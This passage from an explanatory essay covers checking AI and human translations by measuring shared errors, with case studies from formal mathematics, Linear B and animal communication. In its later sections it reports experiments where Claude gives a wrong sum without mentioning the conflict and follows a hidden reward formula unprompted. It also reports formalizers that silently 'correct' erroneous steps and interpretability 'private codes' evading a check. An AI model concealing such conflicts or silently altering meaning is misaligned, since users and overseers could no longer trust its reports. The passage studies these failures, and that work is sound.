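The same formula shows what a second check adds, if *p* now stands for the share of errors that each check misses. Two checks that each miss 40% of errors will together miss 16% if their misses are unrelated, and 28% if the correlation is 0.5. When the checks have different miss rates, *p* and *q*, the share that both miss is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

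In the Pali study, the combination of novelty and peer disagreement missed 60 of the 207 major errors, and back-translation missed 68. If their misses had been unrelated, both checks would have missed about 20 of the same errors, but they missed 49, a correlation of about 0.66. So back-translation added little mainly because it tended to miss the same errors.

Two decompilers give a more encouraging example. Ghidra and LLM4Decompile both failed on 35 of the 291 GitHub functions in the Decompile-Diverge tests, compared with about 30 expected if their failures were unrelated. The correlation was only about 0.09, even though LLM4Decompile works by rewriting Ghidra's output. Ghidra's failures were mostly functions that didn't compile, while most of LLM4Decompile's failures compiled but behaved differently from the original.

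### Programmers who never met

Engineers have long hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson's 1980s paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

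Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't have been the whole explanation.

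Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points form a long, thin triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents.

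Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) compared twelve models on 224 problems and found that combining different models reduced the dependence between their failures but did not remove it. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying mistake.

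### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

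Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. They also found that language model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy.

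Later studies measured the correlation directly. They express it as an *effective number* of judges, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.39, no number of judges is worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two answers.

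| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the judges' errors are debatable, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other.

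A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but someone who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. On the same task, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found more overlap between a Gemma model and a large Qwen model than between two Qwen models of different sizes.

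The errors of leading models and small ones are only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average in the study by Hossain and colleagues. But using a small model as a check creates a lot of work, because the small judges were wrong on about 34% of items and the leading ones on about 8%. By the formula, a second leading judge would disagree with the first on about 6.5 of every 100 items and expose 3.2 of the first judge's 8 errors. A small judge would expose 4.4 of those errors but disagree on about 35 items. The stronger judges in the Pali study also showed that ability matters as well as independence.

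A reader can estimate how correlated their own translators' errors are from a sample of passages with trusted translations, as Hossain and colleagues also recommend. When there are no trusted translations, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests counting the cases in which several models contradict themselves in the same way. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so this count gives a minimum for how often the models share errors, but it misses shared errors that are consistent with each other.

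### Judges of formal statements

Using a judge avoids comparing the wording of two translations. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two judges can stand in for human reviewers in formal mathematics. Its rule accepts a Lean statement if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

The rule matched the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 statements by Aristotle, an AI system for formal mathematics. Six statements didn't compile, and 47 of the remaining 53 were faithful, so accepting every statement that compiled and rejecting the rest would have matched the reviewers on 53, only one fewer. The judges caught four of the six unfaithful statements that compiled, but they also rejected three faithful ones.

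The judges were much more useful with a less reliable translator, the researchers' own AI agent. Of its 198 statements that compiled, the rule rejected 67, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of those were wrong. An expert checked a sample of 70 accepted statements and found 67 faithful. If the other accepted statements were similar, judging reduced the share of wrong statements from about 30% of those that compiled to about 4% of those accepted.

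Most of this protection came from one judge. Gemini also accepted 98.7% of the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding it changed few verdicts, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the two judges' agreement is "not independent confirmation." In one example, the source statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library uses the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in Lean but doesn't contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave the formal version 6 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so a single human reader might have missed the problem too.

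When translators improve, an old judge can reject more good translations for each real error it catches. This loss of precision is usual when errors become rarer. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a later review attributed only four of those rejections to translation errors. Opus 5.5 took part in the review and so judged some of its own work. However, Lean also proved that nine pairs of statements that GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent.

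Judges also miss errors that running a specification would expose. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write formal specifications for problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They made the specifications executable and tested them on the site's official test cases and on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. For example, if the task is to find a number's first occurrence in a list, a specification that accepts any occurrence will fail on a list where the number repeats.

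These tests found 191 specifications by GPT-5.3 Codex that compiled but were wrong. When the same model judged them, it accepted 49 (about 26%) as correct. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a specification may well misinterpret it again when judging, so a different model might have done better. The comparison can't measure how many errors the tests missed.

A check that works differently helps only if it catches enough errors. *ProofPatch* (2026) combined a judge that was 84.5% accurate on 1,487 statements with a check based on facts that Lean had verified about the statements. The two made mistakes on different statements, and the Lean-based check was usually right when it flagged a statement. But even its broader version flagged only 8% of the unfaithful statements, and letting the stricter version overrule the judge changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

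### A second compiler

Sometimes a checker can make sure that the second translator or judge is independent. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program. It also passes all of its hidden behavior on to any new copy of itself that it compiles. The compiler's source code is clean, so reading it reveals nothing, and rebuilding the compiler from that source with the compromised compiler reproduces the hidden behavior.

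David A. Wheeler proposed *diverse double-compiling* in 2005 to expose such a compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, and assume that it was used to compile its own source code:

1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler. Call the result B.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

B's bytes will differ from A's even if A is faithful to its source, because the two compilers produce different machine code, much as two translators choose different words. But if A and B are both faithful to the same source, they should behave the same. When each compiles A's source, the results should therefore be identical, provided that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. The second compilation removes the legitimate variation that makes two prose translations hard to compare.

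If A contains Thompson's trick, C will lack it and the bytes won't match, unless the unrelated compiler inserts the trick too. The checker can make that very unlikely by choosing a compiler older than A or by writing a simple one. The unrelated compiler can have bugs, since most bugs that affected the test would cause a false alarm by making the bytes differ. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to know whether it is safe.

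### When the translators disagree

When two translations disagree, the reader knows that something needs checking, but not which version to believe. In the 1857 trial, Rawlinson's translation said the king hunted "wild buffaloes," while Hincks's said "wild elephants." Hincks was right, but nobody could have learned that from the two English texts.

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, assessments of their competence, signs of bias, their track records, and the views of other experts.

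A translator's arguments for a reading are less helpful when the translator is an AI than when it is a person, because a language model can fluently defend either reading. The reader does better to ask each translator for the exact source word behind the disputed phrase and look it up in a dictionary. Talbot left the animal's name in Akkadian, as *amsi*, so later readers at least knew which word to check.

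Goldman argued that the number of experts who agree on a view is, by itself, little evidence for it. A follower who would repeat a guru's opinion whether it was true or false adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand such followers, because the correlation between their opinions and the guru's is 1. Followers who would sometimes notice that the guru was wrong do add some evidence, but possibly not much. Similarly, if a leading model and a small one translate a text differently, a third translation that agrees with the leading model's may just repeat its mistake.

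Assessments such as benchmark scores help if they cover the right language and kind of text. A judge that favors models with mistakes like its own can skew the result much as money or loyalty would. Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A reader can build a track record for both translators by giving them passages that already have reliable translations, preferably unpublished ones that the models can't have seen in training.

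The reader doesn't always have to choose between conflicting translations. If one says to stop taking the kidney medicine and another says to keep taking it, the patient should call the clinic.

### Making a second opinion more independent

Models trained on different data should share fewer errors, but readers can rarely find out what data a model was trained on, and choosing a model from a different company is a poor substitute for knowing. Retraining the same model is even less effective at reducing shared errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random choices made during training. The two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

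Checking a translation with a different kind of method is safer when the artifact allows it. An analyst can compare an LLM's output with that of a rule-based decompiler, and a programmer can run a specification as well as have a judge read it. For neural activations, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer exposed private codes that had passed the check with the original reconstructor.

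Keeping the second translator or judge from seeing the first answer takes almost no effort. Like the blind describer in claimcheck, the second translator should see only the text it has to translate, in a new conversation. Asking the second model to "check this translation" can lead it to accept the first model's reading.

A human who reads the source has a different education and works differently, though people share misconceptions too, as Knight and Leveson found. If this person checked only the passages where the translators disagree, they would miss the errors the translators share, so they should also check some passages where the translators agree. In the example with 3% errors, a random sample of 200 such passages would have about a 96% chance of containing an error if the correlation were 0.5, and about a 17% chance if it were 0.

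## Asking questions whose answers must agree

A reader with a single translation and no access to the source can still catch some errors, because invented details often conflict. Lek and colleagues quote an NLA's description of an activation from a sentence about a performer's real name. Within one excerpt, the description gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Someone who has never seen the sentence can tell that at least two of these are wrong. (All three are. The real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell.)

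If a translation is faithful, the answers it supports to different questions about the source must be compatible, so each extra question is another chance to catch a bad translation. A reader can make a small change to the source and translate it again, ask the same question of the source and the translation, or check whether the parts of the translation are consistent with each other. A contradiction may still come from the source, since a faithful translation of inconsistent testimony will also be inconsistent.

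### Changing the source and translating again

The easiest version is to run the same translation several times and look for differences. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines the errors this misses, in which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between attempts, but as many or more of the repeated ones, so this check misses a greater share of a larger model's errors. The repeated errors often differed between models, so translating with a second model may catch some of them.

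Software testers learn more by changing the source in a way that should have a predictable effect on the translation. This method, called *metamorphic testing*, doesn't require them to know the correct translation. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) explains that swapping one word for a similar one should leave the rest of the translation the same, and that inserting an optional phrase should preserve the sentence's structure. Some tests described in *SemMT* (2020) instead remove a word or replace it with one that isn't a synonym, which should change the translation. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) checks that a noun phrase is translated in much the same way wherever it appears.

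These tests don't require anyone to read the output. A doctor who changes "medicine" to "tablets" in her English instructions can see whether unrelated Chinese characters change as well. Someone holding a Chinese contract can change a 30 to a 40 and check that only that number changes in the English. But a failed test is only a reason to look closer. In many languages, changing "one tablet" to "two tablets" correctly changes other words too, and a word such as "hold" should be translated differently in different sentences.

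Changing the source can expose a definite error by software that formalizes mathematics. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took correct steps from written solutions that people had checked, and made the steps wrong. For example, "if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *a* > *c*" becomes "if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *c* > *a*". A faithful formalization of the altered step is false, so if Lean accepts a proof of the software's version, the software must have changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*.

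In one altered problem that assumed 3ˣ = 5, the formalizer Kimina declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could prove the wrong conclusion. Kimina had correctly declared *x* to be a real number when given the original problem.

Cornish and colleagues used the benchmark, which contains 12,784 steps, to test eight systems. All four specialized formalizers often corrected errors silently, and the ones that handled correct steps best did it most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Silent correction is especially harmful to someone who formalizes an argument to find out whether it is right, because it makes a mistaken argument appear to be confirmed. ChatGPT did this when it fixed a wrong factorization while translating it into Lean.

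Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a formalizer that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would pass perfectly.

### Questions for the source and the translation

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates the kind of question table that helped English speakers judge Spanish health guidance. One model lists the facts in an English text, and a second writes questions about them, such as how many cases a health department reported that day. The second model then answers each question from the original and again from a back-translation, and software scores how well the two answers match, with 1 for identical wording.

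On translations with planted errors, the average score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes of meaning. The method had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small." With naturally occurring errors, the scores were much closer, 0.736 for the mildest category and 0.688 for critical errors, so a single translation's score is a weak indicator of how serious its errors are.

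Ki and colleagues also simulated a reader who accepts or rejects each translation by its score alone. Decisions based on AskQE scores matched professional translators' ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a plain back-translation score. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers, matched the ratings 74.19% of the time. The texts averaged 3.4 questions each, so that rule must have accepted most of the translations. AskQE may therefore have done little better than accepting everything.

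AskQE is for people who understand the original. Someone who can read only the translation can pick out its important facts and ask a multilingual model about each one, showing the model only the original. In the Afghan asylum case, an official could have asked how many people were present at the event. The answer is in effect a second translation of that fact, so it can repeat the first translator's mistake. Ki and colleagues also found that answering questions across languages worked less well than answering them from a back-translation.

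### Testing what follows from a formal statement

A formal statement can answer questions through what it implies. *The Faithfulness Gap* uses *consequence probes*, statements that should or should not follow from the theorem. The method has four steps:

1. A program damages the English theorem in a known way, for example by dropping an assumption.
2. A language model writes probes that follow from one version of the theorem but not the other.
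3. A model puts the probes into Lean and discards any that don't compile.
4. Lean's automatic methods spend up to 30 seconds on each probe, trying to prove or refute that it follows from the formal statement. Unexpected results count against the statement.

A function that is continuous on a closed interval is also uniformly continuous there, which is a stronger property. An AI formalization of this theorem left out the word "closed." A probe about the function 1/*x* on the open interval from 0 to 1 exposed the omission, because that function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

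The paper's benchmark, DriftBench, consists of English theorems from six areas of mathematics, each with a Lean version. Fixed rules were used to plant errors such as swapped quantifiers, missing assumptions and wrong types in more than half of the Lean versions. The table shows how many planted errors each check caught at a false alarm rate of 2% to 3%.

| Check | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| The statement compiles | 11.4% |
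| Lean's automatic methods can prove it | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| An LLM judge | 63.3% |
| Consequence probes | 89.6% |

The probes caught only 66% of the wrong types, but that was the best result for those errors. The figures warrant some caution because the paper's reporting is careless. The stated size of DriftBench is 2,183 pairs, but the breakdown adds up to 2,132, and the abstract attributes the 41.2% to compiling.

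The logic is also a problem, because any theorem implies any other. One of the paper's examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. The formal version swaps the quantifiers, so it means only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because both can be the same point. A natural probe for the real theorem is that the function has an upper bound. But that is also a theorem, so a strong enough prover could derive it from the trivial version, or without any premise. The probe can distinguish the two statements only if the prover is too weak to prove the upper bound unaided.

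In the paper's case studies, the probes catch two errors, both of which made the formal statement false. The method may still be useful if most real errors also make the statement false. On 384 AI-written formalizations, it agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

One undetected error turned a true theorem into a false one, though the paper treats it as a difference of convention. The original theorem was that a group homomorphism (a map between groups that respects their operation) is injective if its kernel is trivial. In other words, if only the identity maps to the identity, no two elements map to the same place. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, which don't require inverses, and passed every probe. The monoid version fails for the map that sends each pair (*a*, *b*) of non-negative whole numbers to *a* + *b*. Only (0, 0) maps to 0, but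 (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to 1.

A narrower test avoids the problem with true theorems. If a question has only one answer, Lean should accept a proof of only one answer to a faithful formal version. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 12 candies shared among children who each get 4. A formalizer left out the 4, so its version required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted proofs that the answer was 3 and that it was 6, so the formal statement had to be wrong.

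Lin and colleagues trained a model to look for such double proofs. It flagged 225 statements written by three open formalizers (6.1% of their total) and 1.8% of the problems formalized by the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Two strong LLM judges then examined the 225 statements. Both called 187 of them unfaithful. Both called 17 faithful and reversed those verdicts only after they were told that Lean had accepted two answers, so the contradiction exposed errors that both judges had missed.

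Statements that the test does not flag have often barely been tested. In the main experiment with the open formalizers, Lean accepted an answer for only 46% of the statements, so the test could not have found a contradiction in the rest.

### Claims that recur

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in an NLA's claim when it recurs at neighboring tokens. To test this, they ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more often true of the text, but the ten descriptions are far from independent because the same verbalizer produced them all.

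Discarding every claim that appears only once would lose some of the most useful ones. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested NLAs on models trained to keep a word secret. Descriptions from the start of the model's reply mentioned the word far more often than descriptions from anywhere else. When a model invented a fact, by contrast, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention.

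The position of a claim can be informative. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, but not as a sign that it had planned to deceive.

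### The shuffle test for animal translators

For animal communication, there may be no bilingual speaker and no reliable way to question the source. Reading the English is not enough to check a translation. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) gives three AI translations of one text in Santali, a South Asian language. One is about a religion, one about a railway line, and one about children and wild animals. All three are fluent, and readers can't tell from the English which one is real.

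The researchers, who work with the whale communication project CETI, propose a test that needs only the translator and its output:

1. Divide the communication into segments, such as one animal's turn in an exchange.
2. Translate each segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Ask a language model whether the translated segments make more sense in their true order or in a shuffled one.
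4. Repeat this with other shuffles. The score is the share of comparisons that the true order wins.

Guessing would give a score of 0.5. A translator that sees the whole exchange can invent a coherent story, so each segment must be translated separately. The translator then has no way to make its inventions follow from each other.

In the paper's imaginary example, a young whale asks its mother to dive. She says they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the young whale says it was fifty, and she promises to dive after ten more. These lines would make less sense in most other orders. But a cow's repeated calls of "I'm here. Where are you?" would make equal sense in almost any order. Even a perfect translation of them would score about 0.5, so a low score doesn't show that a translator is bad.

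Paradise and colleagues used human languages to test whether a high score means a translation is good. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little written material online, and had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of each article. Six paragraphs can be put in 719 wrong orders, and the researchers tried ten of them. GPT-5 compared each wrong order with the true one twice, with their positions swapped, because some models tend to favor whichever text comes first. On original English articles, GPT-5 recognized the true order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

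GPT-4 separately graded each translation against the English version of the article. The correlation between these grades and the shuffle scores was 0.54 across all 1,500 combinations of article and translator. It rose to 0.96 when the researchers averaged the scores for each translator and to 0.86 when they averaged them for each language.

They repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be unlike human languages, shuffling sentences instead of paragraphs. The correlations were 0.78 by translator and 0.94 by language.

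The test therefore looks useful for ranking translators, but a correlation of 0.54 is too weak to justify accepting an individual article's translation. Even the rankings may have been fairly easy to get right, since the translators ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. For the invented languages, the translators also received a full description of the language, which nobody has for whales. On the other hand, the English Wikipedia articles weren't exact translations of the originals, which probably lowered the correlations.

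The test assumes that the segments make sense separately, that their order matters, and that the judge can recognize a sensible order. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) warns that a model trained on shuffled texts has probably learned to recognize signs of shuffling instead of coherence. Paradise and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 for the task, but it could still rely on superficial clues. If the segments were numbered in order, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly, though a person reading the output would quickly notice the problem.

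The researchers also argue that listening can replace many of the usual experiments, in which people play recorded sounds to animals. Such experiments can do harm, since sperm whales have broken off dives on hearing killer whale calls. The researchers calculate that if a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, listening alone can come within about 0.05 of the experimenters' result, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, for a quarter of the cost. The calculation works for any loss measure, including the shuffle test, so it doesn't show that the measure tracks meaning.

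### How much plausibility can settle

An earlier paper, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022), explains how plausibility can reveal meaning without parallel texts. It uses three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. An English speaker knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat tiny crustaceans called mysids.

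*Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat." *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and in the English list only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark." Sharks also eat *eog*, which must be salmon, and salmon eat *bennog*, which must be herring.

If we remove *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, the remaining sentences mean that a *siarc* eats an *eog* and an *eog* eats a *bennog*. These could still be sharks, salmon and herring, but they could also be salmon, herring and mysids, which would make every sentence true even though all three animals are wrong.

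Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit on how often such mistakes happen, in a simplified model where languages consist of facts like these. With high probability, the error rate is at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things the English facts cover, *r* is the number that can be named in the unknown language, *d* is the average number of facts about each thing, and *m* is the number of sentences available. The agreement between the two sets of facts is α, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

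More sentences shrink the second part but not the first, because some patterns fit in more than one place no matter how often they recur. Richer languages help with the first part, since each extra fact about an animal rules out some wrong readings. So the theory gives some hope of translating whales, if their communication is complex enough, but less hope of translating cows.

### A wrong translation that never contradicts itself

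Ordinary translations can have the same problem as the Welsh fish. Suppose a German medicine leaflet prescribes an *Esslöffel*, a tablespoon, and the software translates the word as "teaspoon" throughout, so every page of the English gives the same dose. If the reader changes "morning" to "evening" in the German and runs the translation again, only the time of day changes. The sections still make the most sense in their original order. But a patient who follows the translation takes a third of the prescribed dose.

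If an AI translates *Esslöffel* (tablespoon) in a German medicine leaflet as "teaspoon", a consistency check can catch the error only if the leaflet contains other information about the dose. If the leaflet also gives the amount as 15 ml, the English contradicts itself, because a teaspoon holds 5 ml. Asking a model about the dose in the German original might also help, but not if the model misreads *Esslöffel* in the same way.

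A dictionary can show whether a translation has used the wrong meaning of a word throughout, though it can't settle the choice between Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts. Looking up the word once exposes every instance of the mistake. After checking for contradictions, the reader should list the few terms that the decision depends on, find the source word behind each, and look it up.

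## Testing what the translation predicts

A translated leaflet that uses "teaspoon" throughout is internally consistent, but it also predicts things that can be checked outside the leaflet. If the dose is two spoonfuls a day for ten days, the patient needs 100 ml of medicine with a 5 ml teaspoon, or 300 ml with a 15 ml tablespoon. If the pharmacist has supplied a 300 ml bottle, the patient has good reason to doubt "teaspoon", even if they can't read German.

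Passing a check is worth more when a wrong translation would probably have failed it:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a right translation passes) / (chance that a wrong one passes)

Suppose a reader gives a translation a 50% chance of being right. If right translations pass a consistency check 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 80% of the time, passing raises that chance to 54%. If the test is instead a prediction that right translations get right 95% of the time and wrong ones only 5%, passing raises the chance from 50% to 95%. Internal agreement tends to be weak evidence because the translator, human or machine, was already trying to make the text coherent. A correct prediction about an object the translator hasn't seen, such as a bottle, is stronger evidence because the translation can't have been adjusted to fit it.

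### A clay tablet from Pylos

In June 1952 the English architect Michael Ventris concluded that Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, recorded an early form of Greek. Working without a bilingual text, he had grouped signs that seemed to share a consonant or a vowel, then looked for sounds that would turn the sequences of signs on the tablets into words. Finding Greek words proved little by itself, since he might have picked the sounds because they produced Greek words.

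The archaeologist Carl Blegen had just dug up more tablets at Pylos, in southwestern Greece. The following spring, once they were clean enough to read, he tried Ventris's sound values on one that listed vessels, with a picture and a number after each entry. Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, who worked with Ventris, reproduces the text. These are some of the entries:

| Picture | Word beside it | Meaning in Greek |
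|---|---|---|
| Two three-legged cauldrons | *ti-ri-po-de* | pair of tripods |
| One three-legged cauldron | *ti-ri-po* | tripod |
| Pot with four handles | *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared |
| Pot with three handles | *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared |
| Pot with no handles | *a-no-we* | without ears |

Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. Blegen wrote to Ventris, "All this seems too good to be true. Is coincidence excluded?"

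A wrong system would be unlikely to produce words for "four," "three" and "without" at all, let alone "tripod" beside the tripods. Even if it happened to produce the first three, it would put them beside the right pots only one time in six.

The most serious attack was *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script*, by Beattie, a professor of Greek at Edinburgh. He objected that nobody knew which words Ventris had first used to fix the sounds. Chadwick answered with a puzzle in English. A coded message contains two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, they come out as "god," "dog," "go," "do," "good" and "odd." It doesn't matter which word the codebreaker guessed first, because a wrong guess would have turned the others into nonsense. This is a good reply, but it still relies on the readings agreeing with each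 other. The tablet from Pylos provides evidence beyond that agreement, as long as Ventris hadn't seen it.

Beattie later alleged that he had. The dates make that very hard to believe. Ventris circulated his case for Greek on June 1, 1952, and the excavators found the tablet's two pieces on June 4 and June 10. They kept them in a locked box until late July, and nobody could read the tablet until it was cleaned.

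Critics also complained that the spelling was too loose. One sign could stand for as many as 70 different syllables, so a three-sign word might seem to have 343,000 readings, and a determined scholar could find Greek in almost anything. Chadwick replied that the choice for one sign rules out many choices for the next, and that the resulting word must also suit the context. A better answer is to try the method on something that isn't Greek. One critic, Young, told a story in which modern scholars' names, spelled in Linear B, could all be read as the names of Greek gods. Palaima (2017) calls the story apocryphal and points out that Young's own name (*do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*) and those of five other skeptics don't produce the name of any god. This is the right kind of test, though six names are a small control group.

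The match didn't confirm every word. Three narrow-necked jars on the tablet are called *qe-to*, which has no obvious Greek counterpart. One entry uses the form for a pair beside the number 1, which Chadwick attributes to a mistake by the scribe. One such explanation is tolerable among so many matches, but relying on them is risky because enough of them could be used to defend any translation.

In 1955 Chadwick found another fragment in a museum storeroom in Crete. It completed a tablet with two rows of horse-like heads and supplied the opening words, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which match the Greek for "horses" and "asses." The museum's director, until then a skeptic, began to change his mind. The drawings support the claim that both words refer to something like a horse, but they barely distinguish the two animals, so they are little evidence that the second word means "ass."

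### Editing a description and watching the model

Nobody can draw a picture of a neural activation, but researchers can change one and see what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test the NLA's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end its couplet with "rabbit":

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse," "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese."
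2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added this difference, suitably scaled, to Claude's real activation at the end of the first line, and let the model continue.

With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The second line of one couplet read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse." The push worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat." Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description changed nothing in Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

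The result is useful evidence against a private code. If the NLA had been using "rabbit" and "mouse" with their meanings swapped, the edit would have pushed the rhyme away from "mouse". But adding something mouse-like to an activation may make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. The edit did not change the words "odd" or "even," so it can't have worked by promoting the answer's own words. The experiment is therefore better evidence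 than the rhyme experiment that the description captured something the model used. However, the behavior depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Looking for evidence elsewhere

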